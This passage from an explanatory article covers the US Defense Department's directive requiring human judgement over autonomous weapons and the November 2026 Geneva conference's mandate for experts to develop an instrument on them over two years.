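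American domestic policy includes some of the wording that the Geneva text seems to lack. It requires engineers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that they intended, or else stop or seek further input from the operator. The Pentagon must also verify and test the weapons under realistic conditions.

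The main institutional check is a senior review. High-ranking civilian officials and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a similar group decides again before troops receive them. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but lawyers must still review the weapon. The directive defines an operator as a person (Sari, 2026), so software cannot supply the operator's judgement.

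Senior reviewers have months to determine whether a weapon can be used safely, and can refuse it if it can't, but they cannot know where a hospital will be on the day of an attack. The directive relies on the commander's judgement for that, and the word "appropriate" sets no minimum for how much judgement is required. Mako and Al-Thani, who are sympathetic to the flexible standard, think it may work in short engagements but could become a formality in a long war with very many targets. They cite the disputed accounts of 20-second approvals in Gaza, and recommend minimum review procedures, more explainable systems and stricter control for high-risk functions.

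A directive is also easier to change than a treaty. The president ordered an update in June 2026, with a 90-day deadline. By late September that deadline had passed or was about to, and the Pentagon had not released the update. Until it does, nobody outside the government can tell whether the design requirements and the senior review will remain.

### Two more years

Support for a treaty was broad when the parties met for their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, or about 55 per cent of them. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate. Because the parties decide by consensus, majority support was not enough to open negotiations.

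After five days of talks, the conference agreed early on Saturday 21 November that the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument. Most countries wanted it to be legally binding, but the United States and Russia were opposed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

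Under the new mandate, the experts must produce an instrument rather than only elements of one, and they may now recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, Anews reports. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

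The experts will start with the gaps that delegations named in September. The United States wants more work on how existing law applies to these weapons and on when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also suggests legal and technical subgroups and a voluntary exchange of national practice. France's list adds testing, accountability and changes to mission parameters, so both built-in limits and social conditions are under discussion again. Switzerland would accept an instrument in which some parts bind states and others are political promises.

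States that want faster progress could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. They would avoid the veto and could include the ICRC's two restrictions and a firmer standard of control. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and India, South Africa, South Korea and Russia have warned against moving the work elsewhere or splitting it between forums. If the work stays in the convention, the parties will have a text to consider by late 2028, and any one of them could still stop it from becoming a binding protocol.
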